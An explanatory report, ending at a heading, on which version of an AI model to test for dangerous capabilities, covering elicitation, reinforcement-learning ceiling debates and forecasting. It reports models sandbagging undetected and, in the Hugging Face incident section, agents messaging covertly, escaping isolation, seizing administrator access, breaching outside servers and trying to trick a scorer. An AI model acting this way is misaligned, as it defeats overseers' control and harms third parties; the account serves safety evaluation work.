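# Which version of an AI model to test for dangerous capabilities

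## The stages of training and what a capability test is meant to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. These tests usually cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies run them on new models and use the results to decide how much protection a model needs before outsiders can use it. But a model goes through many versions before release and more afterwards, and each result applies only to the version tested. One version may cross a threshold for dangerous capability when another does not, so the choice of version can change the test's conclusion.

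### How developers make a model

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages, which often overlap: data collection, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and updates after deployment.

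In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result, called the base model, has broad knowledge but is not yet an assistant. If given a question, it may answer it, or it may continue with a list of more questions.

Post-training covers all the training after that. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the training process rewards those that people prefer or, in mathematics and code, those that pass an automatic check. Refusal training uses similar methods to teach the model to turn down harmful requests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training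 on examples of harmless responses to imitate and on pairs of responses in which the harmless one is labeled as better.

Most leading companies publish little about these steps, but the Allen Institute for AI documented all of them for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of pretraining for the larger model, on up to 1,024 chips, followed by about 9 days of post-training. The developers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. From one base model they made a reasoning model, a quicker chat model and an experimental line that went straight to reinforcement learning. They later improved the reasoning model with more reinforcement learning. Post-training was much shorter than pretraining, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training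 and from extra computation when models are used.

The term "base model" refers more to a point in the training schedule than to a fixed kind of model. Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a late phase of base-model training to prepare the model for later training. Zyphra went further with the model in its *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), including long worked reasoning in every phase before post-training and making it most of the data in the later phases. Two base models can therefore differ a good deal in how much of post-training's work has already been done. Developers also sometimes release unfinished versions. Instella-MoE's developers released weights from every major training stage (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026).

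To turn a finished set of weights into a product, the developer combines the model with tools such as web search, a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), and filters that block harmful requests or answers. The deployed system includes all of these parts, along with monitoring and rules about who may use it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with other software.

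Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from being misused. Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects remain in every copy of the model, though further training can undo them. Filters and account checks run on the developer's own computers, so they can't stop misuse by someone who has their own copy of the weights.

The release candidate is the checkpoint that the developer intends to release unless testing gives a reason not to. Staff often use the model inside the company first (internal deployment). Outsiders then use it through an app or a programming interface, or download it in an open-weight release, which the developer cannot recall. The developer later updates the model, often through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

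### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Before testing, developers have to decide how much dangerous ability is too much. A capability threshold is a level at which a developer or government says stronger measures are needed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds such thresholds in nine. One threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and then use them.

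Nobody can test that directly, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins such as a multiple-choice exam on the steps of making a pathogen. They then judge what score corresponds to the threshold. Human experts often supply the reference point. The reasoning, according to the Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 industry report *Frontier Capability Assessments*, is that if a novice working with the model still does far worse than an expert on key technical tasks, that is evidence that the obstacle remains.

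Scores also depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance in a test through better prompts, tools, repeated tries or fine-tuning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times using techniques that included letting the model use tools and reason step by step. Testers usually aim to match what a motivated attacker would do, and how much effort that requires is still an open question.

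Elicitation is meant to show what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) call these "capability" and "propensity" in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that account, a model that refuses a task has not tried it, so the refusal does not show whether it could do the task.

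Capabilities and propensities are also modelled differently in mathematical terms. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard model of test-taking, which puts the chance of success on a question at 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. In this model, more ability always raises the chance of success. For a propensity such as caution, the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success peaks in a middle band. A reckless system fails, and so does one too timid to act.

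They warn that propensity tests often mix up propensity with capability or with refusal mechanisms. Dangerous-capability tests can have the reverse problem, mistaking a model's refusal to answer for a lack of ability. If a model refuses nine questions in ten, the ability formula gives a very low θ, although the model may have lost none of its knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) deals with this by separately measuring the model's score on harmless stand-in questions and its readiness to respond to dangerous ones, then multiplying the two. The product is a rough measure, and it is too high if the model is worse at the dangerous questions than at the harmless ones.

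Inclination is also a risk in its own right. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user wants, if the user is malicious, and that a model can disobey its developers without being dangerous. In July 2026, danger and disobedience occurred together. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

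A model might also do badly on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum did not yet consider models sandbagging on their own a significant risk. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that it had become more common for models to tell test settings apart from real use. A low score can therefore come from inability, refusal, weak elicitation or sandbagging, and testers can't tell which from the score alone.

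### From the version tested to the version in use

Suppose a developer tests version A of a model, customers use version B, and an attacker could obtain version C. The test gives direct evidence only about A. Any conclusion about B or C requires a reason to think that version resembles A in the capability being tested.

Safety engineers use the term "substitution" for this kind of step, in which a claim about one object becomes a claim about a similar object. A side-claim has to justify treating the two as similar. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses substitution in an example argument that an AI system is too limited to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The argument substitutes one set of tasks for another, moving from the system's failure on hacking exercises to its inability to carry out real attacks. Moving from one version of a model to another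 has the same form and needs its own side-claim.

The tested version's score is a reasonable ceiling for the released version if the developer has only added refusal training and filters since the test, but not if the model has had two more weeks of reinforcement learning on code. The Frontier Model Forum lists testing the release model, or one very similar to it, as good practice. Some developers are exploring whether they can test a nearby snapshot and then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within bounds. The Forum says these techniques are "not yet reliable", so developers leave a margin for error.

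Version C is harder to test because the attacker decides what it will be. According to Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024), an argument from inability requires that the model fail the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them, and that it continue to fail as people modify it during deployment. Outsiders keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited period.

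Readers cannot check any of this unless the developer says what A was. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that covers the exact version tested, the safeguards active during the test, and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, then compared the standard with three reports from spring 2025, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation or stated concrete conditions that would have shown its capability conclusions to be wrong.

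### Ruling a danger out and measuring what remains

Which version of the model to test depends on what the test is for. Some tests are meant to rule out a danger by showing that the model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues call this an inability argument. For this purpose, the tester should err toward a score that is too high, because the argument works only if even the inflated score is low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore recommends testing models "whose capabilities are not suppressed by mitigations".

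Other tests are meant to measure the risk that remains with the safeguards on, so the tester attacks the safeguards as a misuser would. A good result supports what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, which is an argument that the system cannot do the harmful thing given its existing safeguards. The argument holds only for the kinds of access and attack the testers tried.

A high score on a capability test may leave a danger open without demonstrating it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself. Low scores also call for caution. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research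 Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability, and cited a system that was found only after release to give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 200-question test of laboratory troubleshooting, chosen for its relevance to biological weapons, and sets the threshold at 60%. The developer tests five versions of one model, including a helpful-only version, which follows instructions without refusing harmful ones.

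| Version | Score | Against the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35% | Below |
| Snapshot partway through post-training | 48% | Below |
| Helpful-only model | 63% | Above |
| Released system | 6% | Below |
| Copy fine-tuned for the task | 70% | Above |

Three versions fall below the line and two above it, and all five scores can be accurate.

Suppose the released system refuses nine questions in ten and answers the rest as well as the helpful-only model, which scores 63. The released system then scores 0.1 × 63, or about 6, even though it still has all the knowledge. A developer who read the 6 as inability would conclude that the model needs no safeguards, when the safeguards produced the low score. The 6 is more useful as a measure of remaining risk, at least for a user who asks plainly. An attacker whose phrasing gets past the refusals half the time would score about 32, and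 one who always gets past them would score 63.

The base model's 35 and the snapshot's 48 can serve as early warnings. Developers often set a warning score below the threshold to leave time to prepare safeguards, and the snapshot would have passed a warning score of 45. Neither result is an upper limit on what the model can do, since the helpful-only model scores 15 points more than the snapshot and 28 more than the base model. Some of the 28-point gap may come from the base model's trouble with the question format rather than missing knowledge.

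How much the 70 matters depends on who can make such a copy. If the weights stay secure on the company's computers and customers cannot fine-tune the model, outsiders cannot make one. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with the skill and the data can make one, and 70 is the number to plan for.

The scores are also subject to sampling error. A score of 63% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the helpful-only model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 70% and may not be above the line. More questions would narrow that range, but they would not remove the 57-point gap between the helpful-only model and the released system.

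## Testing the base model

A developer can test the base model as soon as pretraining ends, before refusal training can hide any of its knowledge. Every later version is built from the base model. If none of them can exceed its abilities, one early test could cover them all, and a developer who found a danger would still have time to prepare safeguards. Researchers disagree about whether the base model sets such a limit, and most of their evidence comes from mathematics and programming rather than weapons.

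### Getting answers from a base model

A base model continues text, so the tester has to write a prompt that the answer would naturally follow. Testers usually start the prompt with a few example questions and good answers, then add the real question. They also draw many samples, since much of what a base model produces is badly formatted or irrelevant. Drawing many samples can even work without the examples. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, and left out worked examples so that both would get the same prompt. The base models often produced nonsense, but they still solved hard problems when given enough tries.

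Long tasks with tools are more difficult. An agent works through a scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. It has to give each command in the exact form the scaffold accepts, read the output, and continue for dozens of steps. Base models have had little or no training to do this. *APTBench* (2025) avoids the problem by turning records of agent work into fixed questions, but these can't show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes.

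Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, ran base models as agents without changing their weights. They present each task as an unfinished log, which the base model continues. Headings mark the model's thinking, and tags mark its commands and the results. The first three steps come from another model's run on the same task, which the researchers checked for anything that gave away the solution. The base model gets one hint if it submits without changing any file, and one if it keeps repeating a command.

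The base version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B solved 4% of a set of 100 software repairs per try when everything was in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% with the log format. A tester who used only JSON would have missed most of the model's ability.

Even with this help, base models did worse than their post-trained versions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software projects, the Qwen base model solved 34% of the tasks per try and the post-trained version solved 49%. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, the figures were 38% and 74%. The post-trained models used an ordinary scaffold without the opening steps, so the gaps only roughly measure what post-training added. The logs give better evidence of why base models fail. After a failed test, the Qwen base model made a valid new edit 32% of the time, compared with 64% for the post-trained version. More than a third of the MiMo base model's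 runs ended with no change to the code.

### The argument for a ceiling

The argument for relying on the base model is that a model gets its knowledge mainly from pretraining, and that post-training mostly brings out what the model has already learned. If both claims are true, a thorough test of the base model should find any dangerous ability that a later version could have.

The premise that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining is the safer one, at least for facts. Pretraining takes up most of the training effort, as it did for Olmo 3. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) puts the typical cost of fine-tuning at under 1% of the original training cost. Effort is only indirect evidence of where knowledge comes from, but proposals to keep dangerous material out of pretraining data depend on the same premise. A model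 can still pick up a missing fact later, from fine-tuning data or a web search, and a test of the base model would not detect that.

Skills are less clearly tied to one stage. Qin and colleagues also tested snapshots of a model they had pretrained. It solved 10% of the SWE-bench tasks per try before they added records of agent-like work to the pretraining data, and 27% at the end of the stage that included those records. They also lengthened the text the model could handle during that stage, which may explain some of the improvement. A developer that left such training until later would have a weaker-looking base model, even if the finished model were equally good.

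Whether post-training mostly brings out existing abilities is much harder to settle. The main dispute is about reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the method behind today's reasoning models. A model that improves at a task may have learned something new, or it may succeed more often at what it could already do occasionally. Researchers can't tell which from a single try per question, so they give the model many tries, both before and after the training.

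### Counting tries

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A 2% chance per try becomes 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, over 100 tries.

That calculation holds for one problem and can mislead if applied to an average. Suppose a model has a 4% chance on half the questions in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average is also 2%, but 100 tries per question bring its score to only about 49%. Researchers therefore estimate pass@k separately for each question. They draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a success:

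pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 10 samples, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Repeated failure does not rule out a capability. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

A high pass@k helps an attacker only if they can recognise the right answer. Someone trying to break into a computer can run 100 attacks and see which one works. But if a model gives someone 100 protocols for growing a pathogen, only two of which would work, they must test them in a laboratory or know enough to pick out the good ones, and someone who knows that much needs the model less. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, which they distinguish from its practical usefulness.

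### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In April 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning mostly does not give models new reasoning abilities. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 tries per problem. The trained models did better on one try, but the starting models overtook them as the number of tries grew. The mathematics comparisons started from true base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but the programming comparisons started from models that had already had some post-training.

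Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition-style mathematics questions kept out of the training data, show the pattern:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 try | Solved in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score with one try but lowered its score with 256 tries by five points. With many tries at the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

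One objection is that with many tries, a model can get lucky, since bad reasoning in mathematics sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues checked the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest questions it had solved in an easier set, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and counted a success only when both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By that count, the trained model beat its base at every number of tries up to 1,024. This stricter count seems better for dangerous capabilities, since a person following a protocol needs the steps to be right.

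Another reply was that Yue and colleagues had studied models with too little reinforcement learning. In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA presented ProRL, a method for much longer training, and argued that it does extend a model's reasoning. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several ProRL researchers, then tested the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?*, allowing up to 16,384 tries on some tasks. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. Both models solved another 2,388. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of tries. On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised the one-try score from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 tries.

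ProRL started from a small model that had already been distilled, meaning trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, rather than from a raw base model. Distillation is a common kind of post-training, and even Yue and colleagues, whose work is the leading evidence for a ceiling, found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, takes a model beyond its base.

### What the 2026 experiments add

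Several papers from 2026 explain why reinforcement learning makes a model able to solve some new problems but unable to solve others it could solve before. The standard method has the model try each question several times and compares the tries. If r is the reward for one try, r̄ the average for the group and σ the spread, training makes that try more or less likely in proportion to (r − r̄)/σ, with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid dividing by zero. When every try fails, r equals r̄ and the model learns nothing from that question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with problems beyond a model's reach.

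To fix this, they picked about 20 problems near the limit, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. They did this for three rounds. This small amount of outside help raised the supposed ceiling. Across five starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average score at 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

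Similarly, the losses occur because training can settle on a wrong approach before the model produces a rare correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds these losses on problems that the base model rarely solves.

A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it solves falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through its data. Between the fifth pass and the last, its one-try score on two hard tests barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its score at 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no observed successes, the score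 at 256 tries rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

The net change may be the right summary for research on reasoning, but not for a danger test, because losses don't cancel gains. A model that forgets how to solve ten geometry problems and learns one step in making a nerve agent has become more dangerous.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. On this account, reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable at steps it can already perform, and that is enough to make long problems solvable because the chances of success at each step multiply. In a hypothetical task of 50 steps, a model that is 80% reliable at each step finishes about once in 70,000 tries, so a test with 256 tries would almost certainly miss the ability. At 95% reliability, it finishes about once in 13 tries, which makes the task achievable in practice even though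 the model has learned no new kind of step.

The latest sceptical result, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), fits this account. It finds that reinforcement learning changes which outputs a model produces, rather than how it internally represents errors in arithmetic. That may well be right about the mechanism, but whether training created an ability or made an extremely rare one common matters little to someone deciding whether a model is dangerous.

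How much training adds also depends on the tasks. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found true gains (up to 42% at 128 tries) only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were just beyond what the model could already do.

Agents matter most for cyberattacks and automated AI research, and the evidence on them leans toward training adding new abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool and gave it 100 questions in which the second search depends on what the first one finds. With 64 tries per question, the trained agent solved 81 and the starting model 77. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one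 time in five, so this is weak evidence. On mathematics without tools, both versions solved 84 out of 100.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger effects. With eight tries and a full allowance of turns, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 34% to 46% on database queries and from 48% to 59% on programming. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of tries grew. But with only a quarter of the turns, the database gain disappeared and the programming score fell below the starting model's. The trained agent was better at recovering from errors and continuing late in a long run, but it did not choose better actions on average. The base models that Qin and colleagues tested were also weak at recovering from errors and continuing through long runs.

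Neither agent study started from a raw base model, and none of the models named in the dispute has more than 32 billion parameters. The experiments are therefore poor guides to how much a leading company's post-training adds. They do show that a base model's one-try score is not a ceiling. Even in Yue and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 10% to 28%. The score over hundreds of tries is a better candidate for a ceiling, but measuring it on long tasks takes a lot of computing and requires a reliable way to check each answer. Distillation can also raise a model above that score.

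### Gains from tools and longer thinking

A model's performance can also improve after pretraining with little or no change to its weights. Davidson and colleagues reviewed such improvements in 2023, including tools, better prompts, scaffolds and ways of choosing the best of several answers. They compared the improvements by estimating how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold.

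Newer estimates are similar in size but no more exact. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared early reasoning models with their likely predecessors, such as OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o. The switch to reasoning raised scores on science and mathematics tests roughly as much as using ten times the pretraining computation would have, with individual estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. About half of the gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which models shared a predecessor, so the tenfold figure is rough. About a tenth of the tests in the study showed essentially no improvement.

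The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared the best available agents with the same generation of models in a very simple scaffold. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised average success on software repairs by almost 40%. The gap had since narrowed, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds now mattered less or the test had become too easy.

A tester can attach tools to a base model, as Qin and colleagues did, but a model that loses track of its task can't get the full benefit from them. A base model's low score therefore leaves more room for later gains on agent tasks than on questions of fact. Failing a biology exam over many tries, with good worked examples, is fair evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but failing to break into a simulated network is much weaker evidence because the model may know every technique involved and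 stop halfway.

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. If the base model already crosses a capability threshold, the developer should assume that later versions will too, and can begin work on safeguards before post-training starts. The test can't measure how well those safeguards will work, because refusal training, filters and other safeguards are not yet in place.

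## Testing during training and before internal use

A developer can test snapshots of a model at any point between the start of pretraining and release. The trend in scores from one snapshot to the next may give early warning of what the finished model will be able to do. The unfinished model could also already do harm inside the company, where it runs code during training and tests and may help staff with their work. That risk depends on what the current snapshot could do with the tools and access it has.

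### Forecasting the finished model

To make a forecast, the developer scores several snapshots on the same test, fits a curve to the scores, and extends it to the planned end of training. In the earlier invented example, with a 200-question laboratory test and a 60% threshold, suppose the developer saved four snapshots during pretraining, each after twice as much computation as the last, with one more doubling to go.

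| Computation so far (units) | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −2.20 |
| 2 | 14% | −1.82 |
| 4 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 8 | 26% | −1.05 |
| 16 (forecast) | 35% | −0.64 |

Scores have to stay between 0% and 100%, so a straight line through the percentages would eventually go wrong. The developer instead converts each score s into log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and fits the line to those:

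ln(s / (1 − s)) = α + β log₂ C

Here C is the computation used so far, α is the log-odds after one unit, and β is the gain in log-odds from each doubling of C. The best-fitting line has α = −2.193 and β = 0.388. After 16 units, or four doublings, it gives −2.193 + 4 × 0.388 = −0.641, which converts back to 35%.

The forecast needs an error band because each score comes from only 200 questions. If the sampling errors are independent, the forecast has a standard error of about 0.22 in log-odds, and the 95% band runs from 26% to 45%. The whole band is below the threshold, but it accounts only for sampling error and depends on the line continuing.

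In the example, the base model scores 35%, exactly as forecast. If post-training then adds 5% to the computation, the score should rise by less than one point according to the fitted line. But the helpful-only model scores 63%, so a developer who relied on the forecast would have been unprepared. Reaching that score along the fitted line would have taken about eight times as much pretraining computation.

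A separate fit for post-training gives a better forecast, but it is still too uncertain. Suppose the snapshot that scored 48% comes halfway through post-training. If the log-odds rise by the same amount in the second half, the final score will be 61%, which is nearly right. But because the fit uses only two scores, the band runs from 46% to 75%, which includes the threshold.

Testing more snapshots would narrow the band, but it can't show the effect of a training stage that hasn't started. For instance, Qin and colleagues added records of agent work late in pretraining, and scores from before that stage couldn't show how those records would affect the model.

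Performance on long tasks is especially hard to forecast. On a 50-step task, raising a model's reliability at each step from 90% to 98% raises its chance of finishing from 0.5% to about 36%. A tester who records only finished tasks may see no successes and then a sudden rise. Scoring individual steps gives an earlier signal, but multiplying their success rates to estimate the chance of finishing assumes that one mistake ends the attempt, and agents can sometimes recover.

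### How well forecasts have done

Published forecasts have a mixed record, and the best-known ones concern ordinary skills. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The prediction was close, but it came from smaller models trained separately, and OpenAI warned that other abilities remained hard to predict.

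*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how test scores change as models grow and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. A developer who relies on one successful forecast is therefore likely to be overconfident about the next.

Forecasts within a single stage look more promising. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to reinforcement learning runs. With a stable training method, they could predict the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part. But they predicted scores on new questions of the same kind as the training questions. A test of weapons knowledge usually covers something the developer did not train for, so forecasts of its scores may be less accurate.

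Given this record, a forecast above the threshold is a good reason to start work on safeguards, but developers shouldn't skip the next test just because a forecast falls below it.

### Cheap tests and expert tests

Expert tests take a lot of work to repeat because specialists have to design tasks, interact with the model and judge its output. By the time they finish, the developer may have a newer snapshot. Automated tests can run on every snapshot. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* argued for automated tests because the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, credited automation with helping the company strike "a good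 balance".

Automated tests can stop being useful just when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how this happened with Astra, which the company released that September as GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. A perfect score can't show how much further the ability goes, and OpenAI also suspected that the training data had included some of the answers. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Each task is worth five percentage points, and a score of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. A test this small can show a large difference between models but not a small rise between snapshots.

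OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This is much more direct evidence of danger than a benchmark score, and no quick test would have provided it. It makes sense to run automated tests on every snapshot and bring in experts at the end of each training stage, or sooner if a score passes a warning level.

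Later checkpoints may also recognize tests or deliberately underperform. Comparing checkpoints can reveal this if one score drops while related abilities keep improving. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest evidence that an unreleased model can do harm comes from OpenAI's own tests in July 2026. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few staff used the research model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part and ran with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI offered to customers.

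In May, agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, although they were supposed to work separately. By May 26, some had reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviors at about that time. In late June, agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

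On July 4 the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The security team took it offline, removed the agents' access and let cybersecurity tests resume on July 7. The people leading the response did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating.

Agents regained internet access the next day. Between July 10 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One GPT-5.6 agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. In a July 28 update to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services.

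Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, and on July 20 it found the connection.

Also on July 19, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The model was from the same family as Astra but had different post-training. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

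OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the events of July 7 to 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organizations identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI had first described the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack did not raise the agents' scores because the company's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get past.

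A test of the released system could have missed nearly all of this behavior. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. This result is reassuring about the product, but not about versions that run inside the company without those protections.

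Testing snapshots during training might have given a warning. OpenAI went back through a training run that contributed to the research model and found that, as the run continued, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to use and serious cases of unauthorized communication became more common. Training had rewarded some of this behavior because it led to completed tasks. Comparing snapshots only for skill would have shown a model getting better at its work, so the comparison has to include how the model gets its results.

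OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its newer monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI took longer to shut the model down than to find it. It blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and reported that all work with the model's family was shut down by July 23. On July 25 it stopped training and running the model and others derived from it. On July 29 it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. Unless a company keeps a reliable list of related checkpoints, one may still be running after the company decides to withdraw a model.

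Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Forlini points out that the company did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how much the wording contributed.

### Astra and the training pause

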